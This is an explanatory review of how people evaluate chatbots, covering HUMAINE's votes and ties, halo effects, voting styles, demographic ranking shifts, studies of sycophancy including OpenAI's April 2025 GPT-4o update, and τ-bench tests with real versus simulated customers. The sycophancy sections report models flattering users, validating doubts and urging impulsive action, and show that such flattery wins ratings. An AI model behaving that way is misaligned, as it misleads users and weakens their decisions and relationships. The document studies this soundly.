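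Models also seem to differ in how safely they behave. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models' scores for avoiding harmful behaviour spanned 38.6 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for being helpful. An AI judge scored the conversations, and in 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with it. The benchmark defines harm broadly, including effects on users' learning and agency, and its models aren't necessarily the ones in HUMAINE. Still, a spread this large makes it hard to believe that 65% of HUMAINE's votes were ties because there were no differences to notice.

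Prolific's other explanation is that trust and safety didn't come up in many of the conversations. When another language model classified the transcripts, the most common topics were health (12.9%), sports (8.8%), technology (8.1%) and cooking (7.6%). If two agents both give a decent recipe for lentil soup, the user has no basis for judging their ethics. Suppose everyone chose a tie when the question didn't apply, and 10% chose a tie when it did. The question would then have to be irrelevant in 61% of conversations to produce 65% ties, since 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65. That seems quite possible for a study in which people mostly looked up information.

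Prolific's later analysis also supports this explanation. Cases where people trusted one agent more but chose the other overall were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. People do seem to distinguish between agents on trust when the topic gives them a reason to.

But people may not be able to judge even when the topic is relevant. If two agents give different doses for a painkiller, most users can't tell which is dangerous, just as AMIE's patients couldn't check a diagnosis, so a tie is the honest answer. The question also combines reliability, transparency, ethics and safety, so a participant who finds one agent more reliable and the other more careful may choose a tie.

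Ties on safety are probably common mainly because ordinary conversations don't test it, and partly because users have limited ability to judge it. Researchers could check this by comparing tie rates between topics. If ties are much rarer in conversations about health than in those about cooking, the main problem is that most conversations don't test safety. If ties are about equally common in both, either the agents are similarly safe or users can't tell them apart, and only experts could determine which.

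Petrova and colleagues conclude that measuring safety requires scenarios designed to test it. Prolific now has separate rankings for this purpose, described in its *Leaderboards*. One uses 904 scenarios that put models under pressure, for example by giving them conflicting instructions. In another, on health, practising clinicians check the models' advice.

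## What lies behind a vote: overall impressions, age and personal style

HUMAINE's participants answer five questions about the same two agents, but their answers may not be independent. In June 2026 Prolific analysed the enlarged dataset, which had 51 models and 50,769 votes that picked a winner. It looked at how the answers relate to each other, how well a computer can predict the winner, and how much the vote depends on the person casting it.

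### One impression or five answers

In a factor analysis of the five answers, one factor explained 65% of the variance, or 3.25 of 5 units. If all the answers correlated equally, each pair would correlate at about 0.56, because 1 + 4 × 0.56 ≈ 3.25. That is high for questions about different qualities, and Prolific attributes this overlap to a halo effect.

When Petrova and colleagues treated task effectiveness and reasoning as separate qualities in their pilot study, the estimated correlation between them was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so participants apparently didn't distinguish between the two.

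As with the Chatbot Usability Scale, though, the answers may also be correlated because agents that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Participants choose the overall winner last, but this doesn't rule out a halo effect, because they may have had a favourite before they saw any of the questions. Researchers could test for a halo effect by giving the same transcript to several readers and asking each of them only one question. One reader's impression can't affect another's answer, so any remaining correlation would have to come from the conversations.

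The questions also aren't completely redundant. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes by how the four specific answers related to the overall choice:

| Pattern | Share of votes | The four specific answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 42% | All favour the overall winner, with at most one tie |
| Focus | 41% | Some favour the overall winner and the rest are ties |
| Flip | 17% | At least one favours the loser |

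Someone might choose the friendlier agent overall but trust the other one more. About one vote in six contains such a contradiction, but a much smaller share of the individual answers contradict the overall choice. If each of the four answers did so independently 4.5% of the time, 1 − 0.955⁴ = 17% of votes would contain at least one contradiction. The specific questions therefore add information mostly through ties, which suggest which qualities didn't decide the vote.

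Small differences between participants' answers to different questions become useful when researchers pool many votes. Bhatia reports that in 199 conversations comparing OpenAI's Terra and Sol, Terra won 74% of the decided votes on task performance but only 61% on communication style. OpenAI can learn from this that Terra's advantage is mainly in task performance, even if each participant was mostly expressing one overall opinion.

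### The 66% limit

Prolific also trained a program to predict people's choice of overall winner from features of the conversation, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, and from quality scores given by a language model. The program was right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and adjusting it changed the result by at most half a percentage point. It did equally well on people whose votes it hadn't trained on, so its success didn't depend on recognising individuals. Using only sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, gave about 59%.

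Prolific then made three more attempts to pass the limit:

- An AI judge read both conversations side by side and picked a winner. Even when it also saw the participant's past reasoning, accuracy changed by only about a point.
- A statistical model assumed that there were several hidden types of voter with different preferences. This brought no improvement.
- A language model looked at people's choices and explained them. Prolific turned the explanations into new features, such as naming sources or committing to a recommendation, and had them scored without revealing who had won. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

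The last result is a warning about explanations of votes, because it is easy to find a plausible reason for a choice that has already been made. People do this too, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites an experiment in which people explained choices they hadn't made.

HUMAINE's 66% limit also depends on which agents people compare, so a different mix could raise or lower it even if people were equally predictable. HUMAINE favours evenly matched pairs, which are the hardest to predict. Pairs of replies from the same model are harder still. In PRISM, a collection of ratings from late 2023, Chen and colleagues correctly predicted which of two such replies a person would prefer only 54.8% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 72.8% for a different set of comparisons, but only after excluding those in which people had at most a slight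 preference.

### Why 65% and 66% needn't match

Prolific suggests that the similarity between 65% and 66% is probably not a coincidence. It argues that if a rating is mostly one overall judgement, a predictor can at best recover that judgement, so the factor's share of the variance limits how accurate the predictor can be.

This confuses two quantities. The 65% measures how closely a person's five answers agree with each other, while the 66% measures how often a program correctly predicts one of those answers from the conversation. Their baselines also differ, since a useless predictor is right 50% of the time but explains 0% of the variance.

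The two figures can also be far apart. Suppose every participant picks an agent by tossing a coin and favours it in all five answers. One factor then explains 100% of the variance, but nobody can predict the votes better than chance. Now suppose the five answers are unrelated, but the overall vote always goes to the agent with the shorter replies. One factor then explains only 20% of the variance, but a program that counts words can predict every overall vote. Neither figure limits the other, so the match is most likely a coincidence.

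### Asking the same people twice

The program may make mistakes because it misses something real, such as whether an answer suited the user's circumstances, or because people would choose differently on another day. A better predictor would prove that the old one had missed something, but the remaining mistakes wouldn't have to be noise just because nobody could build one. Researchers have to ask the same people to judge the same pairs again to learn how often their choices change. If someone changes their mind about an identical pair, nothing in the conversation can explain the change. Prolific acknowledges this and plans such a study.

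*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which used personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons in which they had originally preferred one reply. They chose the same reply in 51 cases (68%). They repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones (74% against 59%), but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

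Even a precise figure for consistency would leave some doubt about how predictable people are. Two different situations would both produce 68%:

- Everyone has an 80% chance of choosing their preferred reply each time. They repeat their choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and a perfect predictor is right 80% of the time.
- People are certain about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest. They repeat their choice in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of cases, and a perfect predictor is also right 68% of the time.

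These are the two extremes, so a consistency of 68% means that the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%. If HUMAINE's participants were equally consistent, Prolific's program could be 2 to 14 points below the best possible accuracy. Ten people are far too few to establish this, and their pairs were chosen to differ substantially, which may have made their choices easier to repeat.

HUMAINE would also be awkward to repeat. If participants held their conversations again, the agents would reply differently, so the pairs would no longer be the same. Participants would have to reread the old transcripts instead, and some would remember which agent they had chosen.

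In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should routinely repeat some questions, because people often answer without having an opinion. They don't think inconsistent answers simply cancel out. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Personal voting styles

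People seem to have habits in how they vote. Prolific found about 15 finer patterns within sweeps, focuses and flips. Participants who had shown a pattern once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again, even with other agents and topics. At that rate, a pattern that makes up 5% of all votes would account for about 13% of the later votes of someone who had already shown it, and most of that person's votes would still follow other patterns.

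Prolific also sorted the 2,386 people with at least five comparisons into types. About 40% were "selective reasoners", who usually based their choices on some of the qualities, and 27% were "decisive sweepers". Some of the sweepers may have been careless, since clicking the same agent five times produces a perfect sweep.

How readily someone calls a tie also depends partly on the person. Prolific measured how well a program could distinguish ties from decided votes using AUC, the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen decided vote higher than a randomly chosen tie. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Giving the program a person's earlier votes raised the AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70.

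Prolific concludes that people largely agree on which agent is better when they pick one, and differ mainly in whether they pick one at all. HUMAINE can't test this directly because only one person judged each conversation. But *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had several people compare the same 120 pairs of answers and found a similar pattern. Among five of them, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a choice of one answer. When two people both chose an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The study excluded a sixth person for agreeing less with the others, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it was.

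People also have different tastes. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people rewarded features such as length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. But participants typically had only six conversations each, too few to measure their tastes precisely. Adding personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved them by 1.11 percentage points.

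This doesn't seem to have changed much with time and newer models. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later. Chen and colleagues report that tuning a model to one person's preferences was only marginally better than tuning it to the whole group's.

Prolific argues that voting style matters far more than demographics, because an agent's share of wins can differ by 25 to 40 points between voting patterns. This comparison isn't fair, because a participant's age is known before the vote, while the pattern is calculated from the vote. For example, agents that people like but don't trust are bound to do well among votes in which the overall winner lost on trust. Prolific accepts that the patterns describe votes and can't predict them. It is now giving participants psychological questionnaires to see whether these predict voting style.

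### Age, ethnicity and politics

In the original HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues measured how far each model's rank in a demographic group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons under 35. Among people aged 55 or over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in Britain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both countries. Older people also called a tie on the overall winner more often (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

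Some of this movement is due to chance. Agents averaged fewer than 200 comparisons in each group, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) estimates that even 260 direct votes leave a typical error of 3 points in a win rate. Partial pooling reduces the effect of these errors on HUMAINE's rankings but can't remove it. The groups were similar in size, so chance should affect the shifts for age, ethnicity and politics about equally, and the larger shift for age is probably real. The order of ethnicity and politics is much less certain. In its earlier post on HUMAINE, Prolific described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, the reverse of the order in the paper.

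Researchers could estimate the role of chance by shuffling the participants' ages and recalculating the shifts. Even a real difference between age groups might partly come from differences in topic, because participants chose what to talk about.

These results appear compatible with Prolific's later analysis, in which demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure comes from how much people write in their optional comments, not from which agent they choose. Demographic groups also have almost the same mix of voting styles, differing by about one percentage point, but people of different ages could vote in the same style and still prefer different agents.

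Even if demographics explained less than 1% of the choices themselves, they could still move the rankings. In July 2026 Terra was 27th of 54 models, close to the middle, and Bhatia puts its win rate against 11th-placed GPT-5.2 Chat at 43%. Sixteen places therefore correspond to a difference of only 7 points from an even match, or about 0.44 points per place. If the models are evenly spaced, the win rates against an average opponent look like this:

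| Place | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 22nd | 52.2% |
| 23rd | 51.8% |
| 24th | 51.3% |
| 25th | 50.9% |
| 26th | 50.4% |
| 27th | 50.0% |

Suppose younger people choose the 27th-ranked agent 52% of the time and older people 48%, while the other agents' win rates stay the same. The agent would then rank 23rd among younger people and 31st among older people.

Yet age barely helps predict how any one person will vote. If the two age groups are equally large, the variance between them is 0.02² = 0.0004, and the total variance of a vote split evenly between two options is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Age therefore explains 0.0004 / 0.25 = 0.16% of the variance. Someone who knows a voter's age can predict the vote correctly 52% of the time instead of 50%.

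The original study had only 28 models, so adjacent places in its ranking were probably about twice as far apart. An average shift of 2.8 places would then correspond to roughly 2.4 points, which still explains only about 0.2% of the variance. The same reasoning applies to differences between countries. Prolific reports that DeepSeek's models rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK.

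For a travel company whose customers are mostly over 55, older people's ranking is more relevant, provided it is based on enough votes. But if the company asked every customer's age and used the answer to choose between two chatbots as evenly matched as those in the example, only about two more customers in a hundred would get the one they prefer.

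## Flattering chatbots: when high ratings and users' interests part

Researchers who rank chatbots usually treat a higher rating or a larger share of votes as a sign of a better chatbot, but users may also reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. Suppose the woman bound for Lisbon asks two booking chatbots whether 35 minutes is enough to change planes in Madrid. One compliments her on her efficient planning, and the other warns her that she will probably miss the second flight. If she rates both straight after the conversation, she could easily rate the first higher. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the merits.

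### Talking over a real conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects users' ratings and their intentions towards other people. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people in the US discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants had to recall an experience very similar to one of four situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in somebody else's business, and about half of the 1,713 people recruited online couldn't. The researchers chose fairly mild, ambiguous conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

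The user and the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, each sent eight messages. The chatbot had one of two instructions, chosen at random. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, one version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as the opposite.

Participants then rated how right their behaviour had been, the quality of the chatbot's replies, and how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. On three items about making amends, they rated whether they should apologise, try to improve the situation, and change something about themselves. Ten more items measured trust in the chatbot's ability and integrity. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the approving chatbot, on scales of about seven points.

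| Rating | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

A company that looked only at quality, trust and willingness to return would mistakenly choose the approving chatbot, and a large study wouldn't be needed to produce this result. The confidence interval for quality implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a study with 150 people per chatbot would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in quality ratings.

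People who had just heard from the disapproving chatbot that their behaviour was unjustified still thought its replies were fairly good. The replies averaged about 5.1 out of 7 for quality, a difference of 9% from the flattering chatbot. Willingness to make amends fell by 10%, from about 4.9 to 4.4, so the average participant still leaned slightly towards making amends after the flattery.

Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore can't show how much of each difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Nobody established who was in the wrong in these conflicts. Some participants may have owed no apology. If so, the disapproving chatbot gave them bad advice and deserved its lower rating.

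Two other experiments in the paper are more convincing. Each of the 1,605 participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Those who read an approving reply were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends than those who read a disapproving one, and they again rated the reply more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. The participants were only imagining these disputes, so they had less at stake.

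In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but it influenced them just as much. A low trust rating therefore doesn't mean users will ignore bad advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an overly flattering model after its users had responded well to it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides paying compliments, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

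One of several changes added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. In such trials, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

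A larger trial wouldn't have prevented this. It would have measured the model's popularity more precisely, but OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. The episode is also limited evidence for expert judgement, because the testers weren't specifically looking for sycophancy and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's account doesn't include the trial's figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update.

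OpenAI has since decided to test for sycophancy before each release. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

Researchers can also ask users directly about flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Their ratings of the more and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large effect for a questionnaire. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic, and most couldn't tell them apart and rated both highly. Flattery is probably easier to notice in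 a conversation about personal behaviour than in technical advice that confirms a wrong guess.

### How many votes flattery wins

HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, so their votes show how much flattery helps in more ordinary conversations. Prolific had a language model score both sides of 49,383 votes for sycophancy, wordiness and substance (how well the agent helped the user achieve their goal), then calculated how each quality affected an agent's odds of winning.

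An odds ratio of 1.33 means that an advantage of one standard deviation in some quality multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33. An agent that would otherwise get half the votes then gets 1.33 / 2.33 = 57% of them. The table gives this share in brackets.

| Quality | All votes pooled | Controlling for the strength of each model |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 (60%) | 1.28 (56%) |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 (57%) | 1.12 (53%) |
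| Wordiness | 0.94 (48%) | 0.96 (49%) |

The pooled estimate can be misleading because models also differ in other ways. Suppose voters don't care about flattery, but the best models happen to flatter more and win 57% of their votes against the rest. The more flattering side then wins 57% of the time, so the odds ratio for flattery is 1.33 even though flattery changed no votes.

The controlled estimate is better evidence that the flattery itself wins votes, because it compares each model with its own usual performance. If model A normally gets 60% of the votes against model B, its odds are 60/40 = 1.5. In conversations where A's lead in flattery is one standard deviation larger than usual, an odds ratio of 1.12 raises the odds to 1.68, or 63% of the votes.

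Prolific attributes the difference between the two estimates to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but because weak models lose more often, this would make the pooled estimate too low, not too high. The stronger models may flatter more, although Prolific says elsewhere that models which rely on flattery rank near the bottom. Alternatively, the controlled estimate of 1.12 may be too low. Errors in the language model's scores pull odds ratios towards 1, and they affect the controlled estimate more because it relies on smaller real differences in flattery.

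Substance matters more than flattery. Prolific found that a more effective agent wins without being wordier or more flattering 2.5 times as often as a less effective agent wins while being wordier or more flattering. The second kind of win makes up only about 7% to 9% of votes, so the two kinds together seem to cover only about a quarter. The gap between their shares has also narrowed, from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Prolific attributes this to models becoming more equal in substance, so that style decides more of the votes.

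Longer replies don't win in HUMAINE, but on Chatbot Arena in 2024 they won often enough that the site corrected for length. Arena measured length in tokens, while Prolific says a language model judged the surface features of replies in HUMAINE. If that model counted only unnecessary words, it may not have judged a long but thorough reply to be wordy. The voters and the chatbots also differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

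Flattery hardly affects HUMAINE's ranking. When Prolific removed the influence of sycophancy, length and unjustified confidence, the new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the old one. Prolific is more worried about developers training models on HUMAINE's votes, because all the models could then become more flattering together, and a ranking that only compares them with each other wouldn't show it.

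### Whether one session is long enough

Most of these ratings come from a single session, but people use chatbots for months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the inner workings of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and talked about themselves, while the cold ones were formal and distant. Like sycophancy, relationship-seeking behaviour can make a chatbot more appealing without making it more useful.

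| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Helpfulness, whole month | no significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional and social health | no significant difference |

A one-day test of these chatbots would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable, so one session would have been enough to compare the chatbots on helpfulness. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, and the warmest put some people off.

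The gap between immediate liking and later wellbeing was clearest when comparing conversation topics. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. Personal conversations were more likeable and engaging at first, but after a month the people who had them had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group (by 0.06 standard deviations). They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the separate group.

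Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants increasingly missed the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they interpret as a sign of dependence. That figure means little by itself, because 25% of people would show this pattern if missing and liking each rose or fell at random. The stronger evidence is that the warm versions produced the pattern in about one more person out of every 23.

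Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length, asking 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice, and some to a more expressive one. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end, and people who trusted it more were also more dependent. These are correlations, and people may equally use a chatbot more because they are becoming lonely.

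People spent the most time with the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), yet they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. A more engaging chatbot therefore isn't always worse for people. But the voice affected how long people talked, so comparing people with equal times can introduce a bias. At six minutes a day, for example, the comparison matches average users of the expressive voice with unusually keen text users. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

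*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy itself over three weeks and included a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked. The 1,364 participants either had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The researchers mostly chose topics that involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because flattery is more likely to do harm there.

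The sycophantic chatbot was rated more helpful and understanding than the neutral one throughout, and its lead in understanding grew. Its appeal didn't wear off, unlike that of the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people and their mood was no worse.

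This is a small effect. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a random user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time. Satisfaction was also one of many outcomes, and not one of the main ones the researchers had set out to test. But a rating of the chatbot couldn't have revealed the effect, however many sessions the study included.

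### Who should judge what is good for users

Users are the best authority on whether a conversation felt clear, pleasant or comforting, because outside readers often misjudge what other people feel. Comfort is also a real benefit. Experts can be paternalistic about what is good for users. For example, Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to make amends as desirable, but someone who always takes the blame might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong.

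Experts can be wrong about the effects of flattery, too. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. Yet chatting with it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that such a chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

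A second version, instructed to be more sycophantic, had almost no effect on the gap. Users rated it very slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points) than the ordinary chatbot, which changed their minds more.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Cheng and colleagues. People may prefer approval to condemnation but see no benefit in more approval from a chatbot that already agrees with them. Dividing a budget also involves less pride than a quarrel with a friend. Decisions that move closer together aren't always better, especially when the right choice depends on personal taste.

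Letting users choose how agreeable their chatbot is would respect their judgement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, argues that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, so they seem to have known, at least in part, what they were choosing. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice won't be enough to prevent harm, which is reasonable if users can't foresee the effects on their relationships.

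A rating given straight after a conversation can't cover what happens later, and it leaves out other people, such as the friend who never gets an apology. Researchers can address part of this without overruling users by asking them again once they know more. The travel company could ask the woman to rate its advice after her trip, when she knows whether she caught the second flight. Cheng and colleagues told their participants at the end whether the chatbot had been instructed to agree with them. Asking for a second rating at that point would have shown whether people still valued the approval once they knew where it came from.

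## Customer-service tasks with real people in place of simulated users

In customer service, researchers can often check at once whether a chatbot served a user well, though the user may learn this only later. If an agent tells a customer that it has cancelled a flight, the airline's database shows whether it did. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"). They also used a language model as a simulated customer, so developers can run hundreds of conversations without recruiting anyone. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated users with real people to see how much difference this makes.

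### How τ-bench scores a conversation

τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database, for example to return an item or rebook a flight. The simulated customer has an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".

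The score is 0 or 1:

reward = (1 if the final database is exactly right) × (1 if the replies contain the required information)

Shop policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so the right outcome is to refund the bottle to Mei's credit card and change nothing else. The agent's replies must also contain "54.04" and "41.64", the two savings in dollars. An agent that refunds the bottle but never mentions the second amount gets a reward of 0. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that only one final database could be right. They concede that a reward of 1 may not be enough for success, because an agent can break the policy by not asking Mei to confirm the return and still get it.

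They also measured consistency by estimating the chance that an agent solves the same task several times in a row. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, both runs are successes in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so its score is 75% for one attempt and 54% for two. In 2024 the best model had a 61% chance of solving a shop task once, but less than a 25% chance of solving it eight times in a row.

Simulated customers are still standard in customer-service tests. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), AI systems build whole customer-service agents, which are then scored in conversations with simulated users.

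### 451 people play the customer

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the US through Prolific. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Participants read the customer's instruction beside the chat window and wrote their own messages to the agent, which was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

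The models were wordier and more polite than people. The table compares people with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the paper uses for many of its examples.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. The person needed eight messages, compared with three for GPT-4o.

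The agent succeeded in 315 of its 495 conversations with people (63.6%) by τ-bench's rule. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. That is the highest of 31 results, so luck probably inflates it a little. But if that simulator also had 495 conversations, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the 14-point gap.

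Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators are an "easy mode" for agents, because they volunteer information, cooperate after mistakes and rarely complain. This is plausible, but participants may also have lowered the success rate by playing their parts badly. A participant who overlooks that Mei wants the bigger saving may agree to the wrong transaction, and the agent then scores 0. Real customers can't make this kind of mistake because they aren't following a script. Success rates were also lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with the participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, which some participants may have had too.

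The researchers tried to prevent this by using GPT-5 to keep only the conversations in which the participant seemed to have played the part and answered the survey properly. In a check on 51 conversations, 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 accepted were good, but it rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If the good conversations it rejected tended to involve unusually blunt or confused customers, the filter made the participants look easier to serve than they were.

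Even when no people take part, success rates depend heavily on which model simulates the customer. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), one model solved 57.0% of the shop tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, when Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the customer and 80.7% when Sonnet 5 did. The ranking of the models changed much less. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same simulated customer.

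### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index measures how closely a simulator resembles real users on a scale from 0 to 100. It is the simple average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, sharing of information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Of the other two, one compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, and the other compares the two groups' survey answers.

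For each feature of behaviour, the formula is:

score = 2 × the smaller value / (simulator's value + people's value) × 100

People wrote very short messages 29% of the time and GPT-4o 1%, so GPT-4o scores 2 × 1 / 30 × 100 = 7. For politeness it scores 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100 = 48. Because the formula depends only on the ratio between the two rates, a small difference in a rare behaviour can greatly lower the score. In a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages. A simulator that never did so would score 0, although the difference is one message in 125. The researchers detected these features with word lists and search patterns, so the score for reactions to errors includes annoyed messages that had nothing to do with an error.

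To compare success rates, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gaps between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, weighting each level by its share of the tasks. For example, if there were only two levels, the agent might solve 90% of the easy tasks with the simulator and 80% with people, and 50% and 30% of the hard ones. If 60% of the tasks were easy, the average gap would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points. The simulator's score would be 100 − 14 = 86.

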